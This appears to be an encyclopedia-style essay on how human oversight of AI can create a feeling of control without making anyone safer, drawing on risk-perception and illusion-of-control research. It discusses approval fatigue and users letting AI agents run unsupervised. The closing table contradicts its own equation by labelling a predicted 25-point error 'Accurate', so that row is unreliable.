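# When perceived control over AI systems diverges from actual safety

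## Perceived control, actual control and safety

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. Hospitals, welfare offices and car makers rely on it as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight can lower the chance that a system harms someone, but it can also make people feel that the chance is low without lowering it.

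*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, separates these two effects by comparing two imaginary hospitals. Both are short of staff and use an AI tool named DocBot to draw up treatment plans. DocBot sets the plans alone at AutoMedica, while doctors at BetterTogether review the plans and may change them. The article asks readers which hospital they would trust more, and why.

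BetterTogether is the natural answer. Explaining why is harder, because the description leaves out the facts needed to tell which hospital is safer: how often DocBot is wrong, how many of its errors the doctors notice, and how often a doctor replaces a good plan with a bad one.

### The basic terms

Perceived control is how far a person believes that they, or someone acting for them, can influence an outcome. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides this belief into contingency (can anyone control this outcome?) and competence (can I control it?). A patient at BetterTogether relies on the doctor's control, and assumes that a bad plan can still be changed before treatment starts and that this doctor would recognise one. Vicarious control is control that someone else, such as a doctor or pilot, holds on behalf of the person at risk.

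Actual control is how far a person's interventions really change the outcome. The psychologist Ellen Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 control-related terms and made the split between objective and subjective control one of the foundations of the scheme. In the laboratory, researchers can put a number on the objective side. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* describes the method, which starts from four counts: how often the outcome follows when the person acts, how often it fails to follow, and the same two counts for when the person does nothing. A common summary is the difference between two rates:

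ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a light comes on in 30 of the 40 trials in which someone presses a button, and also in 30 of the 40 trials in which they don't. ΔP is then zero, however strongly the person feels that the button works. An illusion of control is the belief that one has more influence than one really does. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone knows the true ΔP, because nobody can set the contingency and record every outcome. To learn it, BetterTogether would have to compare what happens to plans that its doctors review with what happens to similar plans that they don't review. Watching the doctors work would not be enough.

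Safety means low expected harm, which depends on both how likely harms are and how bad they would be. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard to oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judging it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, and it may be higher or lower than the expected harm. Trust is willingness to rely on a system or institution when it could cause harm.

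Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it becomes especially likely when a system works well, because a sensible person then turns their attention to other tasks.

### Authority, ability and results

A reviewer may have full authority over a decision and still be unable to improve it. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge to recognize a risk and know what would avert it, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce risk. An overseer whose stop button does not work lacks the first of these. A doctor at BetterTogether may have the power to reject any plan but, if DocBot's reasoning is opaque even to the doctor, lack the knowledge to decide which plans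 to reject.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a real case in which perceived and actual control diverged in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, so to a job seeker they would have appeared to have the final say. But they had too many clients, too little training and no clear rules about when to override, and the system displayed its results in a way that made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

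Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019. It failed because management intended to issue a high volume of notices, even though staff, according to the EDPS, could in theory have stopped wrong ones and understood enough to do so.

Even a reviewer who changes many outcomes may not make anyone safer. The In-Mind article supposes that DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right and human doctors 80%, and asks how often the doctors could tell DocBot's good answers from its bad ones. Two rates decide whether review helps. The catch rate, c, is the share of the AI system's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the share of correct answers is

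0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × c

and this exceeds 0.9 only if c is more than nine times f. Take a doctor who catches half of DocBot's errors and spoils one good answer in ten. BetterTogether ends up with 86% correct, against 90% at AutoMedica. If the doctor spoils only one in fifty, BetterTogether reaches about 93%. These values of c and f are invented, and how real reviewers perform is an empirical matter. The sum also treats all errors as equally bad, which safety does not. A doctor who spoils a fair number of minor decisions but stops the few lethal ones could make BetterTogether the safer hospital even at 86%.

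Safety is also possible without control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that brakes by itself in an emergency, faster than anyone could correct it. A person might adjust the trigger distance beforehand, but nobody can interrupt the braking. Cars with automatic emergency braking nonetheless run into the vehicle in front less often than cars without it, because of the work engineers did in design and testing before the cars reached drivers.

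### Forms of human oversight

Most writing on the subject describes the human's role by its position relative to a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux find this spatial picture unhelpful and define the role causally, by whether the decision would take effect if the human did nothing. The human is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would but the human can divert it. A screen that waits for approval makes the human a gate, and a screen that allows ten seconds for a veto makes the human a switch, though the two screens may look almost alike.

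A single example makes it easier to see what each form lets a person do. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability.

A radiologist who must approve every report can keep a wrong one from reaching the patient, but only if they notice the error. Checking each report takes time, and the radiologist may be tempted to sign from habit. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and stop to ask the user's permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving actions but stop paying close attention to them. Many users drop the approval step altogether. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, a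 programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it even more freedom.

Under monitoring, the tool would sort the scans itself while a clinician watched and overrode it when necessary. The clinician can still act in time for the current patient, but only if something draws their attention to the right scan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that, for agents, this requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

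In review after the fact, a safety officer studies the tool's accumulated results, and the hospital may then stop using it for certain groups of patients. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors similarly read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and comment on its answers. Such review can reveal patterns that no single case would show, but in Baum and Laux's account it shapes only later decisions, so it does not help the patient whose bleed the tool missed last month. This limit matters more when the harm is irreversible, as with a wrong operation. EU rules on online platforms, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, also bring qualified staff into content moderation only after the automated decision, but a wrongly deleted post can be restored.

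Organisations can combine the forms. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether operators can halt an entire system without fear of reprisal and whether someone audits a fixed sample of the decision logs, for example 10%.

There is some disagreement about which of these arrangements count as "human oversight." Baum and Laux reserve the term for people who are prepared and positioned to reduce risk, so someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but does not provide oversight. Policy documents often use the term more loosely. The looser sense is more useful for studying perception, since an outsider usually cannot tell whether a reviewer checks anything before approving it.

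### Four combinations

Perceived control and measured safety can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. "High" and "low" are relative to the obvious alternative. Driving, for example, counts as low in safety because it kills far more people per mile than scheduled air travel, even though it is not reckless.

| | High measured safety | Low measured safety |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived control** | Justified confidence: cutting the power before changing a light fitting; a phone's autocorrect | False reassurance: driving oneself instead of flying; a self-driving test car with a safety driver |
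| **Low perceived control** | Unwarranted fear: sitting in an airliner; automatic emergency braking | Justified fear: riding with a drunk driver; an exam-grading algorithm |

Autocorrect belongs in the first cell mainly because its errors do little harm. The writer can see and undo each change, and the errors the writer misses rarely cause anything worse than embarrassment.

A safety driver can provide false reassurance. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, who was there to take over if the automation failed, had been watching a television show on a phone. One death does not establish an accident rate, but according to the EDPS, the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised the design because Uber had not done enough to make sure that the driver was supervising the car. The driver was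 able to brake but was not paying attention. Gaube and colleagues warn of a related "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Unwarranted fear also causes harm. A driver who dislikes automatic braking may switch it off and lose the protection.

In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used the grading algorithm to standardise grades based on schools' past results. It was a statistical formula, not AI in the current sense, but it raised the same problem. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The lower grades were not necessarily wrong, since teachers can be generous, but students who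 felt powerless and badly treated had good reason to.

People involved with the same system can fall in different cells. The Polish adviser knew how little an override was worth, while the job seeker may not have. People can also be right about safety for a bad reason. If DocBot is excellent and the doctors at BetterTogether sign whatever it produces, a patient who feels safe because of the doctors is safe, but would feel just as safe if DocBot were dangerous. The patient's belief is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the true level of safety, but only by luck. Warranted trust rests on evidence that would look different if the system were unsafe, such as a record of patients' outcomes. The doctors' signatures are not such evidence, because they would sign either way.

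### From signs of control to behaviour

The hospital example implies a causal chain. Signs of control, such as the signature, an override button and a named supervisor, raise perceived control. This lowers perceived risk, which raises trust. Trust then changes behaviour. Patients accept a plan without asking for a second opinion, the hospital extends DocBot to more wards, and a regulator may feel less need for other safeguards. In-Mind's article gives a shorter version, in which the mere presence of a human can make an AI system seem more trustworthy and spread its use even when the human improves nothing. Evidence could contradict any of these links, and people may well trust a supervised system for other reasons, such as expecting a doctor to explain the decision or answer for it.

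Review also affects safety directly, when reviewers catch errors or replace good decisions with worse ones. This effect can be separate from review's effect on perceived control. If the BetterTogether doctors lost their authority to change a plan and patients weren't told, review would no longer affect safety directly but could still affect how much control patients think the doctors have. Perceived control also affects safety through behaviour, because a hospital that trusts DocBot more will use it on more patients, and any remaining errors will reach more of them.

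## Why people judge controllable risks to be smaller

Researchers studied the link between perceived control and perceived risk long before it became a practical question for AI. In the 1970s, public opposition to technologies such as nuclear power puzzled industrialists and regulators, and lack of control became one of the standard explanations. The evidence for this link is fairly good when people judge their own risk, but much weaker when they compare one hazard with another.

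### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the two by trial and error, so the death rates it tolerates would show its preferences. He plotted death rates against benefits and concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

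People often control the risks they choose to take, but choosing a risk is different from controlling it. A holidaymaker chooses to fly but has no influence over the flight. A delivery driver may have had little choice about taking the job, yet steers the van and sets its speed.

The figure of 1,000 is also doubtful. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis on Starr's data. The curve for involuntary risks was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left that point out and fitted curves to the rest, the involuntary and voluntary curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them. The benefit estimates were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person,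 while another reasonable method gave about $100.

Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control was an important factor in whether people accept a risk. But accident records give only the number of people who died, so they can't show how dangerous those people thought the activity was.

### Asking people to rate hazards

The alternative is to ask people how risky they think things are. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) describes this method and reports results from 95 lay people: members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, members of a business club, and college students. Each person scored the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the others relative to it. They also rated each hazard on seven-point scales for nine qualities, including whether people take the risk voluntarily,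 whether it is controllable, whether scientists understand it, how much dread it evokes and how likely its consequences are to be fatal.

Many of these ratings overlap. Hazards that people call voluntary, for instance, also tend to get high marks for being controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together and sums up each group in a single score, much as a school might sum up marks in algebra and geometry as "mathematics". With two factors, and with ratings measured from their average, the calculation looks for numbers that make this approximation as close as possible:

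rating of hazard h on quality q ≈ (a_q × D_h) + (b_q × U_h)

D_h and U_h are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The loadings a_q and b_q measure how closely the quality is associated with each factor. The researchers name the factors afterwards, based on which qualities have large loadings.

### Dread and the unknown

Slovic and his colleagues extended the survey to 18 qualities, and two factors accounted for most of the pattern. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made these factors standard in the field. The dread factor combines dread with fatal and catastrophic consequences, unfair distribution, danger to future generations, involuntary exposure and lack of control. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed to them.

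Nuclear reactors and genetic engineering scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. People saw microwave ovens as unfamiliar but not dreadful, commercial aviation as familiar but dreadful, and cars and bicycles as familiar and not dreadful.

Of the two factors, dread was more closely related to what people wanted done about a hazard. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Experts' judgments of risk instead followed expected annual deaths. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it 20th.

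### Controllability on its own

Lack of control is one of several qualities that make up the dread factor. The factor as a whole correlates with perceived risk, but some of its qualities may have little to do with perceived risk, so this correlation doesn't show that lack of control itself makes a hazard seem riskier. Slovic and colleagues also correlated each quality separately with perceived risk, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

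| Quality | Across the 30 hazards, using average ratings | Across people, mean of the 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Severity of consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Controllability has almost no relationship with perceived risk here. Smoking, alcohol and motorcycles all ranked near the top, though people largely choose these risks and have some control over them. The three lay groups ranked motor vehicles second, fifth and third, and commercial aviation between 16th and 18th. The experts ranked motor vehicles first and aviation 16th. So lay people recognized that cars are the bigger danger, even though drivers have more control than airline passengers.

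Voluntariness is little better at explaining perceived risk. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed a larger survey by the same team, in which 175 people had rated 90 hazards. They used regression to estimate how much each quality matters when the others are held fixed. On its own, involuntary exposure was associated with more dread and, less clearly, with more perceived risk. Both associations nearly disappeared once the analysis included qualities such as danger to future generations. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that voluntariness may stand in for something else, such as fairness or personal benefit.

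Personal benefit may also explain why people judge controllable risks to be smaller. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, people gave lower risk ratings to things that brought them pleasure, and people enjoy many of the things they control, like skiing or driving. Gregory and Mendelsohn left control out of their regression because a risk manager can rarely change it, so their results don't show whether control has an effect of its own once benefit is accounted for.

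### One's own risk

These surveys measure how people judge a hazard in general. In the larger one, "risk" meant the risk of dying across American society. A driver can agree that cars kill many people and still feel safe at the wheel.

The psychologist Frank McKenna tested this in 1993 by asking people to compare their own chance of a road accident with other people's. They thought they were less likely than average to have one as drivers, but not as passengers. If they were just optimistic in general, they should have been equally hopeful in both roles. McKenna and Mark Horswill later asked people watching traffic videos to imagine being either the driver or a passenger, and those imagining they were the driver accepted more risk. This is better evidence of cause than the surveys offer, because the hazard stays the same and only the person's role changes, although imagining driving is not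 the same as driving.

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that harm is less likely to happen to oneself than to others. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Klein and Helweg-Larsen found that people who felt more control over a harm also tended to be more optimistic about avoiding it. The strength of the association varied with who took part and how researchers measured optimism. Because the finding is a correlation, an optimistic temperament could produce both the sense of control and the optimism about the harm.

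In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers how exposed they were to cybersecurity threats compared with people of the same age and IT expertise. Both IT workers and other workers were optimistic, judging themselves less at risk than their peers. The average answer was 1.46 standard deviations below "equally at risk" among IT workers and 0.75 below it among the others. Expertise should not have produced this difference between the groups, since people were comparing themselves with equally expert peers. It may have given the IT workers a stronger sense of control, but the study did not separate that feeling from others, such as familiarity with the threats.

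A person who believes they face less danger than their peers may be right, because some people do. Experiments on the illusion of control test more directly whether such a belief is mistaken.

### Whose control?

One problem with the survey results is that "controllable" is ambiguous. In the larger survey, as Gregory and Mendelsohn describe it, respondents judged whether "proper action" could reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. For a flight, that could mean action by the passenger, the pilot or a regulator. By contrast, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, asked whether a risk was controllable "for the individual exposed" to it. A scheduled flight is highly controllable under the broader wording, because of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, but hardly controllable under the narrower one.

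Human oversight usually gives the person at risk only vicarious control, like that of the doctors at BetterTogether. Evidence that drivers feel safer than passengers concerns personal control, so it provides little information about how reassuring it is to have someone else in control.

Research on reactions to accidents offers some evidence that people's judgments of risk depend on whether experts seem to be in control. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter regulation and reduced reactor operation around the world. Slovic and colleagues attribute this reaction to the impression that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it adequately.

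An earlier study asked 21 women to judge ten invented accidents. In one, a bus skidded on ice and killed 27 people. In another, a reactor accident released radiation inside the plant and killed one. The number of deaths predicted how much suffering the women attributed to an accident, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they thought society should put into preventing another. They worried more and wanted more prevention when an accident revealed more about future danger, and accidents that pointed to a breakdown in safety controls worried them more. The sample was tiny, and a sign that controls have failed differs from a sign that someone is in control. Still, the results suggest that people who can't control a hazard themselves pay attention to whether anyone else can.

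### Averages, words and causes

Psychometric studies usually average everyone's ratings of a hazard before looking for patterns, which cancels out much of the disagreement and makes the fit look better than it would for any one person. Hussain and colleagues collected ratings of 1,004 risks from several thousand people, and their nine qualities accounted for 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. But when Slovic and colleagues correlated different people's ratings of a single hazard, the two strongest correlations, for dread and severity, shrank, as the table's last two columns show. The correlation for dread fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19.

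Slovic and colleagues reply that the relationships inevitably shrink somewhat when individual ratings replace averages. One person's ratings contain errors that averaging reduces, and people use the ends of a scale differently. And if everyone dreads nuclear power, differences in dread can't explain differences in perceived risk, even if dread is why everyone thinks it risky. Gardner and colleagues avoided this last problem by recruiting people who were likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Across 367 people, they found many of the same relationships that the averages had shown. Slovic and colleagues still claim only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals, which seems fair. Their reply also does little to support a role for controllability, which was only weakly related to perceived risk even in the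 averages.

A rating may also describe the hazard but reveal little about how the rater thinks. Anyone who knows what a bicycle and a reactor are will call the bicycle more controllable, whether or not control affects how safe they feel. Hussain and colleagues provide some support for this concern, though that was not their aim. Their statistical model used only the words people associate with each hazard, with no ratings of control or dread, and accounted for 75% of the variation in average perceived risk. Much of what the surveys measure may therefore be the shared meaning of words such as "reactor". Hussain and colleagues interpret the overlap between word associations and survey ratings more favourably, as a sign that the psychologists who designed the surveys chose their questions well.

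Researchers can reduce the problem by letting people answer in their own words. When Earle and Lindell did this in a study of industrial hazards, nobody mentioned future generations, a concern that had seemed important when questionnaires asked about it.

Correlations also can't show that feeling in control changes how risky people think a hazard is. To test this, Slovic and colleagues proposed inventing hazards and varying each quality independently, so that a controllable hazard is no more familiar or enjoyable than an uncontrollable one. They warned that some combinations might not exist in reality and would be hard to judge.

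Whether control belongs to the dread factor depends on the hazards and questions researchers choose. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined how Americans viewed COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure separated from dread and formed a third factor. Hussain and colleagues likewise found that their second factor did not match the traditional "unknown risk" factor. A high dread score is therefore poor evidence that people think a hazard is uncontrollable.

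### Where AI falls

Carbone and colleagues asked the Italian workers in their study to rate seven digital hazards, including phishing, malware and generative AI, which they defined as software, such as ChatGPT, that creates text, images or video. Only generative AI rated high on both dread and the unknown, as nuclear power had decades earlier. The workers found it the least familiar and most uncertain of the seven.

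Yet they also rated it, along with internet browsing, as the least risky. They rated credential theft, identity theft and malware as the riskiest. For every hazard, people who felt more dread saw more risk, but their ratings on the unknown factor were only weakly related to perceived risk, so an unfamiliar technology need not seem dangerous. Benefits may also have influenced the ratings, as they did in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis. People who use ChatGPT at work have a reason to rate it as less risky, though Carbone and colleagues did not ask about benefits.

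The study can't show how far control shaped these judgments, because it asked whether harmful effects were controllable without specifying by whom, and the researchers averaged the answers with four other ratings to get the dread score. In April 2025, the workers rated tools that produce something on request. They might judge an AI agent that acts for them quite differently. Hussain and colleagues also included artificial intelligence among their 1,004 risks, but finished collecting ratings in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release gave most people their first direct experience of such a system.

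### What people mean by risk

Lay people and experts can rate a risk differently for reasons other than a mistaken estimate of how many people will die. When Slovic and colleagues asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers were somewhat like the technical estimates. When asked about "risk", the same people also considered catastrophic potential and threats to future generations. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that expected deaths affected ratings of perceived risk but had almost no effect on dread, so making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce dread of it.

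Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments tend to omit. A patient who calls an unsupervised DocBot risky may believe that it makes more mistakes than a doctor. Or the patient may know that it makes fewer, but object that nobody can step in when it is wrong.

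## How accurately people judge their own control

People who feel safer because they have control may be wrong about how much they have. To show this, researchers need a task in which they know how much control people actually have. Tasks that give people no control are the easiest to set up, so much of the research uses lotteries, dice and other games of pure chance.

### Langer's lottery

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), defining it as an expectation of success higher than the true odds justify. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best known of the paper's six studies. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. Langer let 27 of them choose a ticket and gave each of the other 26 a ticket matched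 to one that somebody had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked what price they would accept for their ticket. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket was equally likely to win.

Another of the studies varied how involved people were. Some ticket holders learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over successive days, and others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Those who had learned their numbers over several days were more confident of winning, and 64% of them kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

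Langer argued that this happens because people confuse chance with skill. A chess player who chooses moves carefully, knows the opening and faces a weak opponent is more likely to win. When the same features appear in a game of chance, people react as if those features still helped. Langer identified four such cues: choice, involvement, familiarity and competition.

However, the asking price of a ticket is only indirect evidence of what its owner believes. Some of the office workers may have picked a player they liked. They may also have expected to feel worse if a ticket they had chosen and then sold went on to win. Clark and Wohl add that people tend to value a thing more once they own it. Any of these reasons could lead someone who knew the odds to ask for $8.67.

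### Intention and coincidence

Thompson, Armstrong and Thomas (1998), in *Illusions of control, underestimations, and accuracy*, proposed that people estimate their control with a rule of thumb called the control heuristic. According to *Illusions of Control*, a short review in the journal Current Directions in Psychological Science, people using this rule consider whether they intended the outcome and whether they see a connection between it and what they did. A gambler who wants a six, throws the die and gets a six meets both conditions. The rule works well for light switches and door handles but fails when the outcome would have happened anyway.

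The button and light from the discussion of ΔP show how people can overestimate their control. The button does nothing, but a person who wants the light on will remember the 30 presses that seemed to work. Not pressing would expose the mistake, but someone eager for the light may hardly ever try that. In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016) report that healthy people typically overestimate their control in such tasks, particularly when the good outcome is frequent and earns them money.

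The order of successes matters too. In a companion paper to the lottery studies, Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and rigged the feedback. People whose correct guesses came early thought they were better at predicting than people whose correct guesses were spread out. This result has held up fairly well. Eben, Chen and colleagues ran a preregistered online replication, *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, publishing their plan before collecting data. An entry in FORRT's replication database, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, lists that replication as successful, though with a smaller effect than expected, and a second study by the same team as mixed.

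The heuristic can also make people underestimate their control. If an action works slowly or out of sight, the person may never connect it to its result.

### Choice without an illusion

Choice is the most famous of Langer's cues, but it now has the weakest evidence. Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec, which began studying gambling soon after Langer's paper, struggled to reproduce the effects with coins and dice. Filippin and Crosetto (2016) also found no evidence of an illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports the most thorough test, a set of 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people.

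Seven lottery experiments and two with identical-looking chocolates found no benefit from choosing. In the first lottery experiment, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 5.49 for those who chose and 5.45 for those who didn't. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on one number, and the average bet was 21 cents whether or not they had chosen the number.

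Klusowski and colleagues checked whether their measure responded to real control, since a measure that never changed might just be a poor one. In one version of a new lottery, each of six numbers had a 35% chance of winning. In the other, the chances ranged from 10% for the number one to 60% for the number six, so people who could choose their number could improve their odds. Choosing made no difference to bets in the first version (18 cents either way) but raised them from 20 to 25 cents in the second, which showed that the measure could detect a response to choice when choosing gave people real control.

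People showed an apparent illusion of control when they estimated their chances as percentages. A computer hid a $1 prize in one of three boxes. People who chose their box put its chance of holding the prize at 35.6% on average, while people who were assigned one at random put it at 32.1%. Most participants said all the boxes were equally likely, so a minority produced the difference.

Choosing need not have changed anyone's mind, though. Suppose that 80 people in 100 think the boxes are equally likely, while each of the other 20 has a favourite, to which they give 50%, leaving 25% for each of the other two. If everyone chooses, those 20 take their favourites, and the average estimate for one's own box is

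0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 36.7%

If the computer assigns the boxes, the 20 get their favourites only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%. The two groups' averages differ by more than three points even though both groups hold the same beliefs.

To separate the two explanations, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. In the two experiments with this step, 33% and 26% of them already thought the boxes were unequal, although they had read that the boxes were equal. If choosing creates an illusion, a person's highest estimate for any box should rise afterwards, but it didn't. In the first experiment, it averaged 39.9% before selection, 38.4% after choosing and 39.7% after random assignment.

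Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the three-box test with 3,064 people from a different online panel. Some people gave at least one box a chance outside the range of 33% to 34%: 22.0% of those who had chosen a box, 22.2% of those who had been given one and 20.7% of those who did not have one yet. Monson and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the comparison between people who chose a box and people who were given one, the results were 50 times as likely if choosing has no effect as if it has one. In the comparison between people who chose a box and people who did not have one yet, they were 22 times as likely.

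The mistaken beliefs were more closely linked to superstition. People who agreed with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny" were much more likely to think the boxes were unequal, as were gamblers with more symptoms of problem gambling. Simply having gambled in the past year made no difference.

Clark and Wohl accept that choosing itself changes very little, but suspect that Klusowski and colleagues attacked a straw man. Real lottery players choose birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and Clark and Wohl regard choice as one of several things that can amplify such a belief. This is a reasonable account of gamblers, but it concedes much of the claim that choosing causes the illusion. Langer decided at random who could choose, so that any difference would be an effect of choosing. If the beliefs come first, letting people choose reveals an illusion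 they already had.

### The cues left untested

Neither set of experiments tested competition, familiarity or active involvement. Picking a box takes one click, whereas Langer's ticket holders followed their numbers for days. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that choice might matter more in a longer or more absorbing task.

These gaps help to explain an apparent conflict with *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (Stefan and David, 2013), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. It found a moderate to large average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). In the first experiment by Klusowski and colleagues, choosing had an effect of 0.02, and the upper end of the interval was only 0.16. But Stefan and David averaged over several cues, and over varied measures that they thought might reflect different phenomena.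 A high asking price and a high estimate of the chance of winning can both be counted as an illusion of control, although regret could produce the first without the second. The average will also be too high if experiments that found no effect went unpublished. The large preregistered experiments are therefore the better guide to the effect of choice. The meta-analysis still gives reason to expect some effect from the other cues, but its size is uncertain.

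Of the factors thought to make people overestimate their control, personal involvement has the most support. Tobias-Webb and colleagues cite a field study in which craps players bet more when they threw the dice themselves, and a laboratory study in which roulette players bet more when they threw the ball instead of the croupier. In another roulette experiment, players could use a handbrake to stop the wheel. They kept using it even when it lowered their chance of winning and losses brought electric shocks. Such behaviour is harder to attribute to politeness or boredom, because the players risked losing money or being shocked. But people are often reluctant to pay for control. In one dice game, 67% of people chose to roll the die themselves when this was free, and only 12% paid to do so.

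Tobias-Webb and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of involvement. A computer dealt 13 cards face down around a wheel, and 78 students won £1 if the ace lay under a "win" segment. In some rounds the segment was fixed, in others the students could rotate it for free, and in others they could rotate it for 10 pence. They were more confident after rotating it, though this could not improve their odds. But a student with a hunch about where the ace was could move the segment there and feel confident because of the hunch. The students were also more likely to rotate the segment when they felt confident. Beliefs formed before the rotation could therefore explain part of the result, as they did with the boxes.

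### Errors in both directions

In games of pure chance, players have no control, so on a scale that starts at zero they can only judge their control correctly or overestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argued that researchers' focus on such situations had created a false impression that people generally overestimate their control. In their own three studies, people who had a great deal of control underestimated it.

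In one task described in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016), people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Those at 0% and 15% overestimated their control, those at 85% underestimated it, and those at 100% judged it correctly.

A simple equation expresses the idea that people make imperfect estimates. Let A be a person's actual control and P their perceived control, both in per cent:

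P = m + b(A − m), with b between 0 and 1

Here m is the level towards which judgments drift, roughly what someone would guess with no evidence. The slope b measures how far the evidence moves them away from that guess. If b were 1, they would always be right, and if it were 0, they would answer m whatever happened. Subtracting A from both sides gives the error:

P − A = (1 − b)(m − A)

So people overestimate their control when it is below m and underestimate it when it is above m, and the error grows with the distance from m. The table uses m = 50 and b = 0.5, chosen only for illustration.

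| Actual control | Predicted judgment | Predicted error | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | +25 points | Overestimate |
| 15% | 32.5% | +17.5 points | Overestimate |
| 85% | 67.5% | −17.5 points | Underestimate |
| 100% | 75% | −25 points | Accurate |

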